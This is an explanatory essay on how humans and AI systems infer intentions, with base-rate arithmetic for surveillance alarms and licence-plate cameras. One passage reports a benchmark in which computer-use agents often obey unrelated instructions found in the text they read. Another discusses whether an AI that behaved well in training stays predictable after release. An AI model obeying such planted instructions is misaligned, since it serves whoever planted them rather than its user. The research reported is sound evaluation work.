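The most common way to narrow down the possible explanations for an action is to limit which goals the software considers. The robot system of Rahimi and colleagues uses one video-language model to propose goals that might explain a clip, keeps five of them, and uses a second such model to pick the one that fits best. Any goal outside those five has, in effect, a prior of zero, so the system can't choose it whatever the video shows.

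Developers can also write rules about which actions belong with which purposes. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for assistive robots that predicts what a person will do next and blocks predictions that contradict its rules. About 97% of the predicted sequences obeyed all the rules the researchers checked, compared with only 74% of the true sequences in their dataset. Such rules make a system's output more consistent, in this case more consistent than the behaviour it was predicting, so consistency alone doesn't show that a system has interpreted a shopper's actions correctly.

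The same dataset has another limitation that would matter in a shop. Shuffling the steps of an episode barely affected how well a program could identify the overall intention. The order of steps may matter little in many household tasks. But a customer who pays and then packs does the same two things as one who packs and then pays, while a thief packs without paying.

Observing more of what a person does usually helps to infer their goal more than adding rules does. If 90% of the 12 thieves and 1% of the 200 customers who bagged the bottle then pass the last till without paying, about 11 thieves and two customers remain, and the probability of theft rises from 6% to 84%. Even this does not establish intent, because the two customers may have forgotten to pay.

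Several weak signs can also provide stronger evidence together, provided that each adds something new. Looking up and down the aisle, pausing and turning towards a corner may all be signs of theft, but a customer looking for a shop assistant does the same things. Software that multiplies their likelihoods as if they were independent will count one piece of evidence three times.

Thieves can imitate a customer's walk, glances and handling of goods, but if they don't pay, the till will have no record of a payment. Linking cameras to till records may therefore be more useful than better analysis of gestures, although it would not catch someone who had swapped a price label.

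Staff can also learn more by walking over and offering help. This puts the shopper in a situation that the footage did not contain, and a customer with nothing to hide may well respond differently from a thief. It works like the unattended till, except that the shop chooses when to try it and an innocent customer loses nothing.

### Predicting what an agent will do in a new setting

An observer might not need to know someone's goal if past behaviour were enough to predict what they will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind (2025) calculate how far such predictions can go for AI agents, not people. Developers want to know whether an AI system that behaved well in training will also behave well after release.

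The calculation rests on the strong assumptions that the agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. Bellot and colleagues call this second condition grounding. The calculation also assumes that the agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for outcomes that the observer can also see.

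In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The observer knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds at each of two blood pressure levels. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one of those levels. Bellot and colleagues construct two possible internal models for the AI that both match everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite choices when patients take the added drug.

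| Setting | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | Treatment 1 |
| With the added drug, under one model | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| With the added drug, under the other model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

For example, the patients might fall into five equally common types. Two of the types already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the training data shows how they respond. Treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The other three types never had that blood pressure in training, so no record of past behaviour can rule out either of two models. In one, treatment 1 works for two of these types and treatment 0 for none. In the other, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 for none.

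The unseen patients make up 60% of the total, so they can shift treatment 1's lead by up to 0.6 in either direction, to anything between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, the lead could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the observations have narrowed the range but haven't settled which treatment the AI will choose. If 90% of patients had had the new blood pressure, the rest could shift the lead by only 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 would have been enough to predict the choice.

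Bellot and colleagues also calculate the range under weaker assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may differ slightly from the facts, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. It widens again if the agent has learned to pursue something that only resembles the outcome the observer measures. The data is useless for this purpose if the observer has no idea how closely the agent's goal and the measured outcome are related, or knows that something about the setting will change but not how. Observing the agent in several settings narrows the range.

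All of this makes a tested AI monitor less predictable in a new building than its record may suggest. People are even harder to predict, because the assumptions fit them badly. An employer does not see a cashier's utility, and cashiers do not try every option often enough for anyone to learn what they believe about each. A cashier's honest record under supervision is some evidence of how they will behave on an unsupervised shift. The evidence is stronger the more closely the supervised shifts resembled that one, and if the cashier's reasons for being honest still apply when nobody is looking.

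### Identical movements, opposite intentions

A tense hand or a slight hurry may be a clue to a person's goal, but a label such as "puts bottle in bag" leaves these out. One theory in neuroscience holds that observers understand people by internally rehearsing the movements they see. It draws on mirror neurons, which researchers first found in macaque monkeys. These neurons are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

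Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, argue that mentally rehearsing an observed movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for reading minds. In their example, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde share a body. Jekyll is a surgeon who takes hold of a scalpel and operates on anaesthetised patients to cure them. Hyde makes exactly the same movements on victims who are awake, because he enjoys their pain. If Dr Watson watches both and rehearses what he sees, he infers the same intention each time, to grasp the scalpel and cut. He can easily tell the two men apart, but he does so by noticing whether the person on the table is anaesthetised.

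In inverse planning terms, the movements are equally likely under both intentions, so observing them does not change the prior. The same is true of the careful thief's movements with a bottle.

The argument depends on the movements being exactly the same, and experimenters have questioned whether they would be. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues recorded people reaching for a bottle either to drink from it or to pour from it. Observers who saw only the reach and the grasp could often tell which the person was about to do, and they did better when the features that distinguished the two movements were more pronounced. In an earlier experiment, *Cooperation or competition?* (2011), Manera and colleagues found that observers could also distinguish people who reached for an object to cooperate with a partner from people who reached for it to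 compete.

In *To eat or not to eat?* (2013), Naish and colleagues measured people as they grasped something either to bring it to the mouth or to put it elsewhere. The reaches differed in acceleration and forearm muscle activity, yet observers could not predict which action was under way until the hand had closed on the object. A movement can therefore contain information that people watching it miss but that a motion-tracking system might in principle use.

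What the successful experiments show is also disputed. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, argues that an observer starts with an idea of someone's intention, and mirror neurons then compute the movement that would carry it out. He denies that the observer can generate the intention from the movement. Observers in experiments of this sort typically choose between purposes that the researchers have named, which is much easier than Watson's task and leaves open how anyone arrives at the right candidates.

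The drinking and pouring results should also transfer least well to theft. People have to hold a bottle differently to pour from it than to drink from it, so the next movement shapes the present one. They don't have to hold an item differently depending on whether they will pay for it in five minutes. Nervousness might still show, but honest people are nervous too, and nobody in these experiments was trying to hide what they were about to do. Skeletons like those in Yao and colleagues' work have no fingers, so a detector that used them could not pick up differences in grip.

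## How well current models infer intentions

People begin inferring goals as babies. In 2023, researchers at New York University showed 11-month-olds animations of simple shapes and tested neural networks on the same material. The infants expected a shape to head for a particular object, not a particular place, and to take an efficient route to it. The networks did not reproduce these expectations.

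Language models can take written tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict what they will do. In a typical test, somebody finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model must say what that person thinks is inside. Some researchers reported near-human scores on these tests in 2023 and 2024. Others suspected the models were matching a familiar pattern, because the classic stories appear in their training text. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

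*INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, avoids familiar stories by using a program to generate 5,760 versions of 24 original templates. A small change, such as whether someone drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, changes the right answer. The study tested 147 people and four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. On stories that needed a single inference, GPT-4o's accuracy was within about three percentage points of people's. All four models had particular trouble with intentions, where their accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points more than people's did, but they did better relative to people when the story was about feelings.

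People had trouble too when a story required two inferences, such as whether an object would break and how upset somebody would be. They answered only about 52% of these questions correctly, and GPT-4o did roughly as well. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the written format may have lowered people's scores, since an answer could depend on whether a character was watching or looking away.

### Acting on what someone else can see

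A model may correctly identify what another person can see and still fail to use that information. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their first test adapts the Director Task, a psychology experiment. A picture shows three blocks on a table, with a partition hiding the largest from a figure on the far side, the director, who asks for "the largest block". The director can't see the hidden block, so they must mean the medium one.

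The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12.0% of the time when asked which block to move. On 78% of trials with the second question, they picked the block that the director couldn't see. In a third version, each model had to state what the director could see before choosing a block.

| Model | What the director sees | Block to move | Block to move, after stating what the director sees |
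|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are correct answers out of 12 scenes. The 12.0% average does not reflect how any one model performed, because Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 12 of the 13 correct answers. The extra question greatly helped several of the other models but barely helped Claude Opus 4.7, which had been nearly perfect at saying what the director could see.

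Zhang and colleagues retested seven of the models after removing the partition or moving the director to the near side of the table, so that the director could see every block. All seven then chose correctly in at least 11 of 12 scenes, which shows that they could tell the sizes apart and understood the request. Most of them had failed earlier because they took "largest" to mean the largest block in their own view.

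In the main test, the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The gains in the last column suggest that models would often do better if they could reason first, which many current products allow. The results also don't show how well the stronger models released since the test would do.

Adults make the same mistake. In one version of the experiment, they reached for an object the other person couldn't see on 24% of trials, compared with 52% for children of about six. Zhang and colleagues also compare models with people by subtracting the score on the second question from the score on the first. The gap averaged 0.59 for the models and about 0.44 for adults, and ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across groups aged 7 to 17. This measure can mislead, because a model that does badly on both questions also has a small gap. Kimi K2.6's gap is 0.42, close to the adult average, although it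 never chose the right block when asked directly.

The skill matters for judging concealment because a ceiling camera may have a full view of an item that a shopper is hiding from staff. Software that treats everything visible to the camera as visible to staff would misjudge who the shopper was hiding the item from, or whether they were hiding it at all.

### Intentions in moving triangles

The second test by Zhang and colleagues uses short silent animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift at random. The tested models described each animation in their own words, and three other AI models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

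On the clips about coaxing and deceiving, the nine models averaged 2.31. In the published research that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults averaged 2.9. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 3.1 and the worst, Grok 4.3, scored 1.0. Gemini 3.0 Pro had a perfect score on the Director Task but scored only 2.9 here, so success at one kind of social inference did not guarantee success at the other.

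The comparison with adults is not entirely fair, because people watched the animations while each model received a single picture made up of 16 numbered stills. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, so the stills were about 1.25 seconds apart. When the stills were numbered, five of the nine models consistently attributed the most intention to the scheming triangles, less to the chasing ones and the least to the drifting ones. None did so without the numbers.

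More worryingly, in further checks on four of the models, reversing the order of the stills hardly changed their average score, which went from 2.65 to 2.56. If one triangle coaxes another out of a box, the reversed clip shows the second triangle going back in, so a viewer following the events should describe them differently. The scores measure only how much intention a description contains, so the models may have told different stories that scored alike. But the result suggests that they relied little on the order of events, which in a shop can distinguish a customer who takes an item from one who puts it back.

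When given only one still from the middle of the clip, the models attributed less intention to the scheming triangles (a score of 1.96) and more to the drifting ones, whose score rose from 0.98 to 1.48. Seeing less of the clip therefore made the models more likely to describe a purpose where there was none.

The AI judges are another weakness. They reproduced published scores for 14 sample descriptions to within half a point, but no person checked how they scored the nine models' own descriptions. Only four of the 12 clips involved coaxing, mocking or deceiving. Even so, the two-point difference between models and adults is much larger than the judges' known error. The models probably read too little intention into stills like these, but the experiment can't show whether they would with continuous video.

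### The same action in different settings

People usually interpret an action by looking at what is around it. Pointing at a cup may mean "give me water" at a dinner table and "clean that" beside a sink full of dirty dishes. *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well systems handle such cases, using 16,297 multiple-choice questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life. The researchers grouped questions that involve the same physical action in different situations and kept a question only if three annotators agreed that it qualified. A system that has only learned what pointing usually means should therefore do poorly.

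People answered 78.5% of the questions correctly, and the best system Li and colleagues tested answered 64.8%. That system combined a video model, a written description of the clip and GPT-4. The difference was greatest for questions about what someone did before or after an action, where an intention connects the two events but isn't stated in the question or the answer. People scored 79% on these questions, and the GPT-4 system scored 51%.

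GPT-4 also scored 54.6% when given only the questions and the five possible answers, without the videos. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Most of the apparent understanding of the videos therefore required only knowledge of what people usually do and why, which works best when people behave as expected.

Li and colleagues then made the questions harder with what they call contrast sets. They replaced one wrong answer with a near-copy of the right one, changing the verb, the noun or the person's gender. If the right answer was "put keyboard on his lap", the new wrong answer might be "put book on his lap" or "put keyboard on her lap".

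| | Original questions | With a similar verb added | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% | 3% |
| GPT-4 system | 64.8% | 59.7% | 8% |
| Same system with ChatGPT | 59.3% | 52.7% | 11% |
| Qwen, a video-language model | 55.9% | 50.3% | 10% |

Changing verbs lowered scores the most, changing nouns lowered them less, and changing genders made almost no difference. Some of the drop may reflect disputable wording. In one clip, a girl puts her hands on the floor before standing up. The official answer is that she did it to "support herself", and a system that chose "balance herself" got no credit, though many people would accept either. The contrast sets show that small changes in wording can sway a system, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean that it misread an intention.

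GPT-4 and the other models in this comparison are several generations old, so the 64.8% doesn't show how well current models perform. The finding about questions answered without video will stay relevant longer because it concerns the test itself. A newer model's high score on IntentQA would mean little unless someone also tested that model without the video.

The same caution applies to the best-known test of home-surveillance footage. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pennsylvania State University gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet videos from doorbell and home cameras, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models disagreed with one another about similar videos. Their advice to call the police often did not match whether the footage showed a crime, and it varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

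Newer models have replaced all three, so these results cannot show what a current model would advise. Higher scores on other tests cannot show that the problem has gone away either. Deciding whether to call the police takes judgement as well as perception, so a model may become much better at recognising a man trying a door handle and remain inconsistent about whether that justifies a call.

### Predicting another player

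Games are a cleaner test of whether a model can predict what someone will do next, because each prediction can soon be checked. In the inspection game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee benefits from shirking only if the employer doesn't inspect, so the employee has to anticipate the employer's choice.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer and adapted to their choices. People averaged 0.545 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371, mainly because it shirked in about 95% of rounds, which the program could easily exploit.

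GPT-4.1 rose to 0.556 after a simple change of instructions required it to predict, before each move, what the employer would do. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported a similar effect in GPT-4, which started taking turns with another player after being asked to predict that player's moves.

Better scores don't always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned over 50% more when it had to predict first, but its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's score rose too, though its predictions were no better than chance. Players who changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so being told to predict first may have helped these models by making them less repetitive. A good score in such a game is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

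Sohail and colleagues found a clearer advance in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 and people each played against three programs, the most sophisticated of which took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. According to the researchers' analysis, people adapted fully only to the simplest program. The conditions favoured GPT-5, which received a written history of the game, while people had three seconds for each move. The programs also followed fixed rules, which may make them easier to predict than a person with their own motives.

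*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines motives with two tests. One is a social prediction game, in which the observer has to predict a player's choices. The original experiment varied the payoffs so that players faced several classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (Brown University, *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*).

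Changing the game can help distinguish motives that lead to the same choice in a single game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns most by betraying a partner who cooperates, and least by cooperating with a partner who betrays. A greedy player betrays to get the largest payoff, and a cautious one betrays to avoid the smallest. In a stag hunt, players get the largest payoff only if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets the smallest, so the greedy player cooperates and the cautious one does not. An observer who understands a player's motive in one game can predict what they will do in the next.

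Shrestha and colleagues found that the best models predicted individual choices nearly as accurately as people did. Unlike people, the models did not improve over successive rounds. In the inspection game, they also failed to apply what they should have learned about a player's motives when the same player faced a new situation. This failure matters more for security than the average score does, because an employer worried about what a cashier will do unsupervised may have seen only supervised shifts.

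Some models also struggle to turn a belief about someone into suitable behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested vision-language models as characters in a simulation. One character knows which of two boxes holds a reward and either helps or misleads another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the models produced no coherent signals, and when signals were present, the models playing the other character failed to use them. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger commercial models.

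### Working out what a user wants

Inferring what a user wants is easier than inferring a thief's intentions, because a user who asks for help usually wants to be understood. Models still often get it wrong. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested models on vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the user wanted a particular toy excavator. The model could question the user, played by another AI model, for up to 15 turns before choosing one of 15 possible tasks.

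Given the vaguest requests, 14 models identified the right task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. In an easier version of the test, with more specific requests and only shopping tasks, people scored 48%, the typical model about 25%, and the best model, GLM-5.1, 36.9%.

People's advantage over the best model is uncertain, since only 50 people took part and the test covered just five products. Results varied greatly between products. Most models nearly always found the right dog treats, while people found them only two times in three. But almost none of the models ever found the right travel mug, which people found 18% of the time. Dai and colleagues turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the scores may understate what the same models can do.

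The typical model's accuracy almost doubled, to 49.5%, when it was given transcripts of the conversations that people had held with the simulated user. With those transcripts, eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had asked the questions. The models could infer the goal from good evidence but were poor at gathering that evidence themselves. GPT-5.4, for example, usually stopped asking questions within about two turns. Software that only watches a camera feed cannot ask questions, so it has to infer intentions without this kind of evidence.

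Asking a person questions does not always help a model infer their goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) used 500 planning puzzles in which a person has told a robot only some of their goals, and the model has to name the missing ones from the person's plan. None of the models asked a question unless instructed to. When they did ask, Gemma-4-26B went from solving 13% of the block-stacking puzzles to 42%, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers.

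One reason is that the models more often added goals the person did not have. The share of Qwen's answers with such additions rose from 11% to 36%, and Gemma's rose from 17% to 33%. The simulated user partly caused this by sometimes giving false information. It also sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer. The study tested only fairly small models that anyone can download, so it does not measure what the strongest systems can do.

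Models can also mistake someone else's instructions for the user's wishes. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on a computer and come across both useful text and unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 completed 73% of tasks in an ordinary test, but it used the useful text and ignored the unrelated instructions in only 23% of cases in this one. Claude Opus 4.7, which was about as capable in the ordinary test, did both in 72% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both in 9%. GPT-5.5 was the best at using the useful text, so its low score came from also obeying the unrelated instructions.

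Training can make a model less confident when it is wrong, even if it is wrong nearly as often. Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by rewarding it for identifying the right product in few turns. Its accuracy rose only from 15% to 24%, but the share of cases in which it was wrong and confident fell from 53% to 19%. In most of the remaining cases it was wrong but uncertain, and a system could use that uncertainty to decide when to refer a decision to a person.

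## Turning a score into an alarm

Even when a model estimates its own uncertainty well, somebody has to decide which scores staff should respond to. Most systems use a threshold for this. Lowering it helps the system find more of the people it is meant to find, but also gives staff more false alarms.

In this example, 100,000 people pass through a station each day, and 10 of them intend to attack someone. No real station has so many attackers, so the example favors the detector. The software gives everyone a score, and the table shows what might happen at four thresholds.

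| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 6 of 10 | 100 | 6% |
| Very high | 3 of 10 | 10 | 23% |

All four rows describe the same detector. A company could cut its false alarms tenfold by changing one number, but its customers would miss more attackers. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore requires that both error rates come from the same detector, decision rule and test data. A brochure that combined "9 of 10" from the second row with "100 false alarms" from the third would advertise performance the detector doesn't have.

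Researchers can also make a detector look better than it is by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results, whereas a buyer has to set it before knowing which alarms will be right. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for testing intrusion detectors in industrial control systems, warns that published figures obtained this way may reflect the design of the test more than the quality of the detector.

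### Precision when attackers are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate p, the true-positive rate TPR (the share of attackers the system flags) and the false-positive rate FPR. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

At the medium threshold, the detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

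- Attackers flagged: 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 of all passers-by, or 9 people
- Harmless people flagged: 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 of all passers-by, or about 1,000 people
- Precision: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

For half the alarms to be right, the station could have only nine false alarms a day. That is a false-positive rate of 9 ÷ 99,990, or about 0.009%, which is one mistake for every 11,000 harmless people. Catching all 10 attackers would raise precision only to 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%.

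Overall accuracy is misleading here. This detector judges 99% of passers-by correctly, but software that never raised an alarm would judge 99.99% correctly.

### When a 2% chance is enough

An alarm can be worth raising even if it is probably wrong, because a missed attack may do far more harm than an unnecessary check. Let q be the probability that a particular person is an attacker, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

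(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the station's managers judge a miss 50 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

We can use the same costs to compare the thresholds in the table. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50, a day at the high threshold costs 300 (100 false alarms and four misses). The very high threshold costs 360, the medium one 1,050 and the low one 5,000. With no detector, the station would miss all 10 attackers, at a cost of 500. So with these costs, the medium threshold is worse than having no detector, even though it catches nine of the 10 attackers.

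The 2% rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the people with a score of 2% are attackers. Many scores, including those of the shop detectors that Yao and colleagues tested, are not probabilities. Even a model that was calibrated in the laboratory can be badly wrong in a station. Suppose its developers trained it on equal numbers of attackers and harmless people, and it gives someone a 99% chance of being an attacker. That score means the person's behaviour is 99 times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless person. At the station, harmless people outnumber attackers by 9,999 to 1, so the real probability is about 1%, which is too low for an alarm.

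Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate. To check the result, they would have to find out how many of the people who scored about 2% were attackers. A group of a hundred would include two on average but might by chance include none or five, so a useful check needs many hundreds of people whose intentions are known.

The rule also depends on the response being mild. Near the cut-off, 49 of every 50 people flagged are harmless, which may be acceptable if a staff member only asks whether they need help. A false alarm does far more harm if armed officers respond. If it does 25 times as much harm, the cut-off rises to 25 ÷ 75, or 33%.

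A false alarm from an automated system can do serious harm when police act on it. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collected 27 cases in which American police stopped or arrested innocent people after errors involving licence-plate cameras. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at people before discovering the mistake. That share is a poor guide to the typical false alarm, because the institute is suing two cities over such cameras and drew its cases from news reports and court records, which probably favour dramatic incidents.

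### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Engineers who protect computer networks have faced the base-rate problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about 10 records. If every 10 records count as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

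On these assumptions, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the lower false-positive rate caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of its alarms that were right would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's performance is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms.

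He expected operators who got mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm. Attackers can exploit this, and he cites an observation from 1948 that the best time for an intruder to tackle an alarm system is during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. The cost rule leaves out this effect because it counts the harm of each false alarm separately, although the hundredth of the day may do more damage than the first.

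Axelsson compared published test results with his target and found that several systems had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close. He had assumed the base rate, and he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms network staff would tolerate. He also stressed that nobody had proved the target unreachable.

Later measurements suggest he was, if anything, too optimistic about the alarms staff would face. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), which recorded between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a real security operations centre, where staff monitor networks for attacks. Only 0.01% of the alerts were for true attacks. Another 27% were for failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a business reason. The centre's precision was therefore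 either 0.01% or 27%, depending on whether the alarm was meant to find failed attempts.

Newer software still has this problem. In *HIDBench* (2026), which tests language models on computer logs, average precision fell from 0.839 on one set of logs to 0.237 on a harder one.

### Ways to raise precision

Axelsson's arithmetic applies to one detector that judges each event once. An operator can do much better by adding a second detector and raising an alarm only when both agree. If the station's second detector had the same error rates as the first, the two together would flag about eight attackers and 10 harmless people a day, so 45% of the alarms would be right.

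The two detectors must make independent mistakes, though. Suppose both react to large bags, so that the second also flags half of the harmless people the first flagged. Then about 500 false alarms remain, and precision is below 2%.

Signals can also build up over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Further alarms about the same user may strengthen the case during the wait, but waiting also gives a real intruder more time. The delay may be tolerable when someone is slowly copying files, but it is much less tolerable when someone on a platform has a knife.

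Another approach is to use the detector only on a group in which attackers are more common. Suppose five of the station's 10 attackers are among 1,000 people who enter a corridor reserved for staff. A detector used only there would flag four or five attackers and about 10 harmless people, a precision of roughly 31%, but it would miss the other five attackers. Precision improves only if attackers really are more common in the chosen group. If managers picked people by nationality, and attackers were no more common among them, precision would stay the same and people of that nationality would bear all the false alarms.

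Network security staff can narrow what triggers an alert by writing more specific rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing such rules, cites research that attributes a tremendous amount of unnecessary work to rules that aren't specific enough. But specific rules are easier to evade. Axelsson notes that a more general description of an attack catches more variations of it but also causes more false alarms.

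The simplest remedy is a quick second check before anyone approaches the person. At 30 seconds each, the station's 1,009 daily alarms would take a reviewer more than eight hours. If the check cleared 99% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the attackers, precision would again be about 45%. A reviewer who only watches the same clip again may repeat the software's mistake, so the check works best when it adds new information. The check also keeps the first response mild, because passers-by the reviewer clears never notice the alarm.

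### Wrong licence plates in Roseville

Software that reads licence plates doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but most of its alarms can still be false. In Roseville, California, Flock Safety cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and alerts the police if it is on a "hotlist" of vehicles linked to thefts, felony warrants or other serious crimes. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that 416 were correct matches. In the other 1,011, or 71%, the software had misread the plate.

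Some headlines, such as Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), present the share of alerts that were wrong as the share of plates that the cameras misread. The share of misread plates could be far lower. Flock says that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If accuracy is 96% and errors are independent, the cameras would read a seven-character plate correctly about 75% of the time (0.96⁷).

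Most misread plates match nothing on the hotlist and cause no alert. But wanted cars are so rare that a few false matches can make most alerts wrong. Suppose one car in 10,000 is wanted. Among a million cars, the cameras would correctly identify about 75 of the 100 wanted ones. If they also mistakenly matched only about 180 of the other 999,900 cars, or one in 5,500, 71% of alerts would be wrong. These figures are invented, since the police message does not include the number of plates read, but they show that Flock's 96% and Roseville's 71% can both be true.

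Flock blamed a "particularly unique deployment" in its reply, which Techdirt quotes from Business Insider. Roseville photographs only the backs of cars, to avoid recording faces, and according to Flock it used older hardware and placed the cameras higher and further away than the company recommends. These conditions could plausibly have blurred the characters, so the 71% may not apply elsewhere. Flock also said that performance had improved significantly, which the police disputed. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show who is right.

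The errors were also correlated. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), the cameras misread a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times. Requiring two of these cameras to agree would therefore not have protected him.

None of the 1,011 misreadings led to a stop or an arrest, because Roseville requires checks that use better evidence than the software had. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers must then see the plate themselves and read it back to the dispatcher. With about two alerts a day, the department can carry out all these checks.

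### Alarms that nobody can check

Roseville could measure precision because a person can check a photograph to see whether the plate matches. Precision is much harder to measure when nobody records what happened after an alarm. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2026), in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, examined two months of alerts from plate readers in police cars, covering 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In 161 other cases the cameras read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen.

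The records do not show what share of all alerts were wrong. The figure of about a third (161 of 498) leaves out 4,575 alerts recorded as "no action taken", which is also what the software enters when an officer selects nothing. The inspector general concluded that the data could not be used to give a complete or accurate account of what officers did.

Missing feedback can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Flock says on its website that nine of every million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management could not verify (*Clocking Flock*, 2026). If that count depends on police reporting mistakes, it leaves out any inaccurate alert that nobody checks.

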